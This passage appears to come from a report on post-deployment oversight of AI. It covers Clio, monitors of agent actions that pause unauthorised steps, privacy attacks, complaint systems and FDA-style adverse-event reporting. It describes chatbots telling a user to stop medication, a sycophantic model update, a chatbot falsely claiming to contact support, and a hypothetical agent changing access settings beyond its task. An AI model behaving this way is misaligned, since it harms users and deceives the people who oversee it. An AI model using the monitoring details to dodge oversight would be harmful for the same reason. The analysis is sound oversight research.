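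For the same reason, the 65% precision of OpenAI's reasoning model is not a reliable forecast for ordinary traffic. If half the examples in that test were dangerous, the model must have flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, its precision would be 17% on a batch where one example in ten was dangerous.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with an alert. Adding a cautious instruction to Claude's prompt has little effect on a harmless user. If the company automatically closed accounts based on the first stage's alerts, it would punish about a hundred harmless users for every harmful one. A sensible company would therefore respond mildly to weak evidence and require a person's judgement for severe responses.

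### How many users are in crisis

The same arithmetic makes it hard to measure how common a rare problem is. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used them to measure real traffic. The headcounts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

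| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would overstate the total. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. These signs appear in text and are not diagnoses.

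OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It gave no error range, but a rough calculation shows that the range could be wide. Suppose the 0.07% for psychosis or mania were the share of users the detector flagged. If the detector also flagged 0.05% of unaffected users and caught 80% of affected ones, the true share would be about 0.025%. If it flagged no unaffected users but caught only half of the affected ones, the true share would be 0.14%, more than five times as high.

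OpenAI also estimated that a model update had cut the rate of replies falling short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is partly a matter of opinion.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users and promises new evaluation methods, but gives no new estimate of how many users are in crisis. The company had already cautioned that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones because its measurement tools change. The hospitals in the sepsis studies had the same problem with changing definitions. To show a trend, a company could run the old and new detectors side by side for a few months, so that readers could tell a change in users from a change in measurement.

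### Finding uses nobody thought to look for

A classifier finds what somebody built it to find. In 2024 Anthropic published a tool for finding the rest. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a large sample of conversations into a map of what people are doing:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants done. One answer might be "write search-engine keywords about garden sheds". Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
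2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the answers that lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
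5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude sorts the thousands of groups into broader categories, and analysts browse them as a tree or a map.

To test this, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that rate the 100 million in the example above would cost about $49,000.

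Clio is useful for safety work because it can find abuse even when each conversation looks innocent. It found a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam and banned them. Anthropic also ran Clio after launching a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, when it did not know what kinds of misuse to expect.

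Tamkin and colleagues also used it to check the classifiers. They had Claude score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for groups of conversations where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes. This is an inexpensive way to find a classifier's weak spots, but it uses one model's scores as the standard for judging another, so it misses mistakes that both make.

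Clio can't find a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. It also can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent. Tamkin and colleagues treat its output as leads to investigate, and Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group.

The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, and outsiders have begun to use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help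 people break its rules, but had no other say over the findings.

That is more independence than outsiders usually get, though Anthropic still ran the tool and nobody on the three teams could read a conversation. The pilot also showed how easily such a tool can mislead. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will always find one, however minor. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the question's wording had produced misleading groups. Group titles can also exaggerate, so that ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups only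 to understand what those categories contain.

### What an action log adds

An agent's conversation with its user may be only a few lines long. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent might reply twenty minutes later that it has finished. An action log records which files the agent opened, which commands it ran, what it deleted, and what each tool returned. A monitor could compare these actions with the user's request and find that the agent also changed the folder's access settings. Some laws now require such logs.

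Even a complete log can be hard to interpret one action at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who has Claude click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which earns money by faking clicks on advertisements, and the difference shows only when many clicks are viewed together.

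One monitoring method summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. A model first writes a short summary of what the user wanted and what happened in each interaction, which can include hundreds of pages of text and screenshots. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, and a model uses them to write a report on the user's overall behaviour, grade the possible harm and cite the interactions behind its judgement. A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random selection of others.

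Human raters judged 96% of the short summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether something harmful had happened. The reports were harder to evaluate because they contained more interpretation. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a behaviour its instructions had not listed. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

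A reviewer reads such a report only after the agent has acted. Newer monitoring is designed to intervene sooner, and it covers the agent as well as the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check both the reasoning and the actions of its Astra models and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review a paused action and let it continue. For customers who use the model through the API, which lets other companies' software call it, the task simply stops.

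OpenAI expects the system to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The base-rate problem applies here too, and it gets worse with long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops one action in 10,000, a task of 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of an unnecessary stop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also notes that the company applies monitoring whenever a customer's copy of GPT-6 Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost".

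### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would not want the company to read what they wrote. Anthropic's main reply is that employees who use Clio for research see only groups of conversations. It promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that these employees have no access to raw conversations. In the 2024 tests, Tamkin and colleagues analyzed 5,000 conversations and found no group containing private information.

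Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that protection in *CLIOPATRA* by running their own copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker could work out the target's medical history from the published descriptions in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when claiming to have found it. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew.

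Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it. Before releasing the data from the 2026 pilot, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify a user. They failed, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require much larger groups in future. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an attacker would not know when the sample would be taken and would have to get enough conversations into a random selection from enormous traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test this kind of attacker, and that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's plans beforehand.

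They would prefer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. At least one research system, Urania, offers formal guarantees. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees would be difficult to apply to Clio's rich written descriptions. Formal guarantees also limit oversight, because a result that barely depends on any one person can reveal little about misuse by only one person.

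These protections apply to research but not to enforcement. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts because they need to know which accounts to ban. Users' privacy then depends on limits on who may see the data and how long the company keeps it. Short retention limits what a leak can expose, but it can also remove evidence of misuse that develops slowly. OpenAI expects someone developing a biological weapon to need the model's help over weeks or months, so a monitor with only the last 30 days of conversations could miss how the project began.

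### Conversations the provider never sees

All of this monitoring requires the provider to have access to the conversations. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, so the developer receives no logs and has no account to close. A company that rents out access to the model may be able to monitor its users, but the developer still can't.

Even when a model is closed, monitoring misses large areas of its use. Anthropic left business and API customers out of both the published Clio results and the 2026 pilot, so neither shows how businesses use the model. It does examine some API traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts say that it will not retain their data.

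When a product runs on a rented model, each company involved sees only part of the evidence. If the vendor of the hiring tool rents its model through an API, the model's provider may see a CV and a ranking but not know which employer asked for the ranking or whom it hired. The employer knows whom it hired but can't see whether the same fault is affecting applicants elsewhere. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises API customers like this vendor to store an ID for each call and consider assigning one to each user, so that they can trace a violation in their own systems. That helps only if the companies then talk to each other, and Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the obstacles to every kind of monitoring.

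Even with full access to the text, a provider could not be sure what the user intends. A novelist and a poisoner can ask the same question, and someone with a harmful plan can split it between several companies' models so that each provider sees only a harmless piece. The provider also can't see what happens after the conversation ends. The transcript is the same whether a user who asks about mixing two medicines goes on to take them, calls a pharmacist or forgets about it.

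## Complaints as evidence of harm

Users know what happened after they used an AI system and may report it. Their complaints can therefore include information that the provider's logs lack, such as a side effect from taking two medicines or the fact that a job went to someone else. But complaints come only from people who noticed a problem, linked it to a product and made the effort to complain, so a regulator who relies on them has to work out how much this selection biases the evidence.

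### How complaints get lost

Before a complaint about an AI system can influence a regulator, the person complaining has to know that AI was involved and find somewhere to complain. Staff then have to send the complaint to the right office, merge duplicates and sort complaints by subject. An analyst compares the number of complaints with the normal level, and someone decides whether to investigate.

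Job applicants often lack the information they need to complain. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that they rarely learn why an employer turned them down and that many never get a reply. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires employers to tell candidates when they use an automated tool. But DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer who decides that its tool falls outside this definition sends no notice, so its applicants don't know there is anything to complain about.

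The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Six months after the law took effect, a spokesman said the department had received none, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). After two years it had received two, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). So few complaints could mean that employers were obeying the law or that complaints weren't reaching the department.

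The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 and published the results in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies and read the department's procedures. They tried the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline and examining the online form. They also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits.

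RiskTemplate reports that three of 12 test calls reached the department. Helpline staff sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. Most of the calls never appeared in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools, and the website had no clear instructions for making one. Nine of the 12 calls failed, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%.

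Bad routing alone can't explain why so few complaints arrived, though. If three in four got lost and two arrived, probably only about eight people tried to complain in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Most applicants with grounds for complaint probably never tried, because they didn't know about the tool, the law or the helpline.

The review of the 32 companies shows that complaints were missing possible violations. The department had found one problem among these companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. Several of these potential violations may come from one company. Every company in the sample had published an audit, so the review could not find employers who had ignored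 the law altogether.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions and better tracking of complaints. But it declined to research why so few people complained, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the auditors had found. Its claim to have seen no evidence is weak, because it had almost no complaints and a poor record of spotting violations, so it would have seen little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department may be changing course. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, and a new commissioner who is more aggressive about enforcement generally.

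### Sorting what arrives

Americans can complain about chatbots to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain a year's complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in total, from a time when it had about 700 million weekly users. Some were about fake ChatGPT websites or subscriptions that were hard to cancel. One person reported that a puppy became sick after they followed ChatGPT's advice on feeding it. In March 2025 a mother in Utah wrote that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number.

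Ninety-three complaints are almost no help in estimating how common such harm is. OpenAI later estimated that roughly 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people in a week, compared with 93 complaints of every kind in a year. The FTC's complaints come mostly from Americans, while OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

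A complaint does not prove what it alleges. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints made to the FTC because the agency had removed personal details. One person told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted it was programmed to deceive users. A chatbot can produce that sentence however it was designed, so the admission is not evidence of how OpenAI built ChatGPT, though the complaint may be good evidence of what the chatbot tells people.

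Analysts also need to identify duplicates. If the Utah mother had also written to her state's attorney general, an analyst should count her complaint once. If her son had complained as well, there would be two reports of one event. Software usually finds duplicates by looking for similar wording, but this is less reliable when people use chatbots to write their complaints. Two strangers who ask the same chatbot for a draft may end up with very similar texts about different events. One complaint to the FTC is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it.

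Sorting complaints by theme is difficult because one complaint can fit several. A user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure complained that ChatGPT had promised to save some writing, which was then lost, and had falsely said it was contacting human support every hour. The user also reported a rise in blood pressure. An analyst could reasonably file this under lost data, deception or injury. If the agency's form allows only one category, people looking for injuries will find the complaint only if it was filed under injury.

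Analysts have long used topic models to sort large numbers of complaints. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each complaint as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. "Escrow", "servicer" and "foreclosure" might form one topic, and a complaint might be 70% about that topic and 30% about rude staff. Analysts don't have to list the topics in advance, but they still have to name them and decide which matter. Newer methods group texts by meaning, as Anthropic's Clio does with conversations. Both methods can put two complaints about the same fault in different groups if people describe it differently.

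Bastani and colleagues applied a topic model to the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which covers products such as mortgages and credit cards. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender, which has to respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this system is designed to settle individual cases. A bank could therefore answer a thousand similar complaints one at a time without anyone investigating why there were so many. Academics have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted, though there may have been some.

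### Testing whether one group complains too much

Complaint counts need a baseline. A rise from 100 complaints to 200 may only mean that a product has twice as many users. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, avoid this problem by comparing each group's share of complaints with its share of users. Those shares stay the same if complaints from every group double. If women are 30% of a lender's applicants but 60% of the people complaining about it, the lender may be treating them worse.

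For each group, let q be its share of the people who use the system, which the analyst must already know, and p its share of the people who report a problem. The analyst chooses a factor β, such as 1.5, and tests two hypotheses:

H₀: p ≤ βq (the group is not over-represented by more than the factor β)

H₁: p > βq (it is)

The test is a form of the betting method described earlier for comparing hiring rates, with the sceptic now betting against H₀. The sceptic's money, W, starts at $1 and changes after each report:

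Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(xₜ − βq))

Here xₜ is 1 if the report came from a member of the group and 0 if not. The stake λₜ lies between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusts it using only earlier reports. The analyst raises an alarm when W reaches m/α, where m is the number of groups tested and α is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them.

For example, suppose applicants over 50 make up 20% of the people a hiring tool assesses, and β is 1.5. The test asks whether they file more than 30% of the complaints. With a fixed stake of 0.5, each complaint from an older applicant multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The first five complaints might go like this:

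| Complaint | From an applicant over 50? | Sceptic's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $1.35 |
| 2 | No | $1.15 |
| 3 | Yes | $1.55 |
| 4 | Yes | $2.09 |
| 5 | No | $1.78 |

With one group and a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm goes off at $20. Reaching that threshold takes about 44 complaints if older applicants really file half of them. Testing ten groups raises the threshold to $200, which takes about 77 complaints, and testing a hundred groups takes about 110. An analyst can therefore check many combinations of age, sex and race with a modest increase in the number of complaints needed. At the rate New York's department received complaints, however, collecting 44 would take 44 years.

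Dai and colleagues also offer a simpler test that counts the group's reports. After t reports, it raises an alarm if the count exceeds

tβq + C√(2.07 t ln(m(2 + log₂t)²/α))

The first term is the largest count expected under H₀, and the second allows for chance and repeated checking. Setting C to ½ gives a strict guarantee against false alarms, but the test would then need about 94 complaints from older applicants instead of 44. A smaller C makes the test faster, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

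### From complaints to harm

An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among complaints, which isn't the same as harm. The two are related by a simple equation:

p/q = (the group's rate of harm ÷ the average rate) × (its complaints per harm ÷ the average)

Applicants over 50, who make up 20% of the total, could therefore produce any of these results:

| Harm, relative to average | Complaints per harm, relative to average | Share of complaints | Over-represented by more than 1.5? |
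|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Same | 50% | Yes |
| Same | 2.5 times | 50% | Yes |
| 2.5 times | 0.4 times | 20% | No |

An analyst can't distinguish the first row from the second using complaints alone, and the group in the third row is badly harmed but never flagged. To address this, Dai and colleagues assume a limit, b, on how much more readily than average any group complains. The group's relative risk of harm is then at least β/b. If an analyst finds over-representation by a factor of 1.75 and assumes that no group files over 1.25 times the average number of complaints per harm, the relative risk is at least 1.4. The analyst can't confirm that assumption from the data, and it only corrects for groups that complain too readily, so it doesn't help detect harm to groups that stay silent.

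Another calculation gives the rate of harm itself. The analyst has to estimate how often harmed and unharmed members of the group report, relative to the average reporting rate for everyone. If unharmed members report at that average rate and harmed members at twice it, a factor of 1.5 implies that at least half the group suffered harm: (1.5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.5. The result depends heavily on these estimates, and regulators will rarely have good ones.

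Dai and colleagues tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from a US government database in the order they arrived, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Even with β at 3, it flagged the young men by 5 April. Studies confirming that young men were the worst-affected group were published later.

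This was a favourable case, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. In 2021, doctors' accounts of individual cases might have prompted the same search, but the test would not have picked myocarditis out of every possible side effect. The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

Their second experiment used 183,000 rejected applications to three large US mortgage lenders in 2019. Here "harm" meant a rejection despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. These are the averages for the betting test over 100 runs:

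| Who complains | Reports until alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the group found | Reports until alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425* | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

*One of the 100 runs raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

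The identified group had a much higher risk than average even when most complaints came from people whose rejections didn't count as harm. The approximate counting test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, it stopped after only 271 reports on average, but the groups it found had a relative risk of just 1.05. The limit b can also easily fail. When everyone rejected complained, one group still filed 2.3 times the average number of complaints per harm because many of its rejected members had poor finances, so an assumed limit of 1.5 would have been wrong for that group.

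The method works only for harms that fall unevenly, because a fault that affects everyone equally leaves the shares unchanged, however serious it is. A deliberate campaign can also trigger a false alarm. In the hiring example, ten complaints in a row from older applicants would raise the sceptic's money from $1 to just over $20 and set off the alarm, and a small group could file that many in an afternoon. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation that includes checking whether the complaints are real.

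### Who complains, and about what

Analysts can sometimes measure how readily people complain. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studies reports that residents of New York and Chicago made to city agencies. An agency can't count problems that nobody reports. But once somebody reports a fallen tree, the agency knows it is there, and further reports of the same tree show how quickly local people report problems.

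Suppose repeat reports of a fallen tree arrive every five days on average in one neighbourhood and every 20 days in another. If reports come at random at these steady rates, and someone moves each tree after ten days, the city will hear about 86 of every 100 fallen trees in the first neighbourhood and 39 of every 100 in the second, on average. Liu and colleagues found large differences in reporting rates between areas in both cities, and these were correlated with socioeconomic characteristics. A city that sent crews wherever reports were most common would neglect areas where people report less.

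Liu and colleagues' method depends on agencies keeping a record of duplicate reports, so an office that deletes them to tidy its database loses the evidence it needs to correct its counts. The method could help with a faulty software update that thousands of users notice, and Liu and colleagues suggest using it for bug reports. It would do little for hiring, where usually only the rejected applicant could report a rejection.

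People also complain only about what they can see. Restaurant reviews are a useful test because health inspectors check the same restaurants. An earlier study had suggested that Yelp reviews could identify dirty restaurants in Seattle. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, reanalysed the data and found that this result depended on comparing only the best and worst restaurants. Across all inspections, reviews added little to predictions based on a restaurant's inspection history.

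*Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) reaches a more mixed conclusion from New York data. Reviews were informative about hygiene that diners experience directly. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) gives pests, spoiled food and food at the wrong temperature as examples. Reviews contained little information about less visible violations. Restaurants that were more prominent on review sites also committed fewer of the violations that reviews detect well. So complaints may improve behaviour, but mainly where customers can see it.

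By that standard, complaints are poorly suited to hiring, because discrimination shows up in the shortlisting rates of hundreds of people and each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the New York audit and warns employers that structured reviews will often find violations that individual complaints do not.

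### Harms nobody thought to measure

The best argument for complaints is that they can reveal problems nobody was looking for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that the model was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release and withdrew the update about a week later. A statistical alarm could have caught the problem only if someone had decided beforehand to measure excessive agreement with users.

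In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues suggest that social media served as a complaint system in this case. Likes and reposts showed that many people had the same problem. But the problem was also easy to demonstrate and often funny, which helped posts about it spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but they led to no comparably quick response. The cause was harder to fix, and Dai and colleagues speculate that the pattern was also easier to dismiss because it was reported as individual stories. The FTC had received the Utah mother's complaint in March, before the April update.

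Dai and colleagues propose permanent systems for collecting reports of bad experiences with a particular AI system. Anyone the AI system affects could submit a report, including people who don't use it themselves, such as a user's family. The organisation running the scheme would analyse the reports together as they arrived, and decide in advance what kinds of pattern should lead to action. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, and companies that pay outsiders to find bugs usually fix each bug separately.

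Narrower projects suggest that pooled reports can be valuable. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that a disproportionate share of these videos came from YouTube's recommendations and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. Both projects set out to measure something specific, so they are better evidence that pooling reports is useful than that it reveals unexpected harms.

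Much would depend on who ran the scheme. The AI company knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it could ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside charity would be more independent, but it would know little beyond what people sent in and would need steady funding. UberCheats, a browser extension that served as an outside check on Uber, no longer exists.

Organisations that buy AI systems may be well placed to gather complaints and act on them. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on software that writes notes of their appointments. The clinicians can compare a note with what the patient said, and the hospital can see which corrections they made. If the comments showed that the software often made mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff at once and press the vendor to fix the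 software. This works because the hospital and its clinicians both want accurate notes. In hiring, by contrast, the buyer is the employer, so a rejected applicant would be complaining to the company that turned them down.

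## Adverse event reporting on the FDA model

US law requires the maker of a heart monitor to keep a file of complaints, decide whether each one describes a reportable event, and send those that do to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. An employer that receives a complaint from a rejected applicant can often file it and do nothing more. Many proposals for overseeing AI would give AI companies a duty like the device maker's.

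### What an "FDA for AI" would copy

The FDA can keep some products off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective, and it collects reports of harm from products already on sale. The best-known proposal to copy the FDA mainly concerns approval before sale. Tutt (2016), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, suggested that a new agency could block complex algorithms with serious safety risks, such as those in self-driving cars, until trials had proved them safe and effective. In a longer law review article with the same title, Tutt argued that criminal law and injury lawsuits would be inadequate to deal with such algorithms. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that this style of oversight could become "check-box certification" and help companies capture their regulator.

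In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, gave the name "algorithmovigilance" to evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of algorithms in healthcare. The name comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale.

Such monitoring matters most where approval is light, as it is for most AI devices. The FDA doesn't require makers to test most of them on patients, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News. Makers can instead point to a device that the FDA has already authorised, even one without AI. MedTech Dive describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were linked to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the study's lead author said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices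 had not been through clinical trials.

### Who reports, and when

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the rules for devices. Drugs and vaccines have their own.

| Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Device manufacturers | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would probably do so if it happened again | 30 calendar days |
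| Device manufacturers, in urgent cases | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | A suspected device-related death (to the FDA and the manufacturer) or serious injury (normally to the manufacturer only) | 10 working days |
| Drug and vaccine manufacturers | A serious reaction that the product's label does not mention | 15 calendar days |

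The time limit for reporting starts when the company or hospital learns of the event. Doctors and patients may report drug reactions but don't have to. For vaccines, the law also requires health professionals to report listed reactions. Those reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the source of the myocarditis reports that Dai and colleagues used to test their method.

Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a radiologist notices in time, the FDA may learn of the error only if someone at the hospital chooses to tell the agency or the manufacturer.

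A device report combines coded fields with a written account. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the fields include the device's brand, model and lot number, the date and type of event, the reporter's occupation, the patient's age, sex and outcome, and what the manufacturer did in response. The agency removes the names of the reporter and the hospital before publication. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database holds four records of it.

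According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the agency receives more than two million device reports a year, or about 5,500 a day, and reviews all of them. The agency adds that a report is not evidence that the device caused the harm.

Manufacturers file more than 95% of these reports, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, so the system relies heavily on companies to report on their own products. They sometimes report late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study that found that, among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

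For drugs, the law also requires the FDA to screen the reports and publish a list of potential signals, which it does in *New safety information or potential signals*. A signal is a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation. Listing a drug doesn't mean the FDA has decided it is dangerous.

### Faster publication, uneven reports

In August 2025 the FDA began releasing adverse event reports on drugs daily instead of quarterly. TechTarget's *FDA begins publishing daily adverse drug reports for drugs biologics* notes that the change left out vaccines and devices, and that outsiders still needed a freedom of information request to read the written accounts.

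In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform that publishes reports in real time. It is meant to replace seven databases that together processed about six million reports a year at an annual cost of about $37 million. The agency planned to add device reports by the end of May, but in July its data page still listed the change as upcoming.

Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the duty to report has not changed but warns that more outsiders will now search the data and misread it. Anyone who recalculates the figures daily for thousands of products will find many chance patterns, just as weekly tests of a hospital's model produce false alarms.

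Faster publication also does not improve what companies send in. For about two decades, the FDA let some device makers file quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, under a programme whose reports were not in the public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. The FDA ended the programme in 2019. However, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that the agency had continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the company recorded an adverse event with no identified problem in the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

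### How analysts find a signal

The FDA usually doesn't know how many people have used a product, so analysts compare reports with other reports. Suppose a database holds 20,000 drug reports, of which 200 concern a new painkiller:

| | Liver injury | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 19,600 | 19,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of liver injuries in the two rows:

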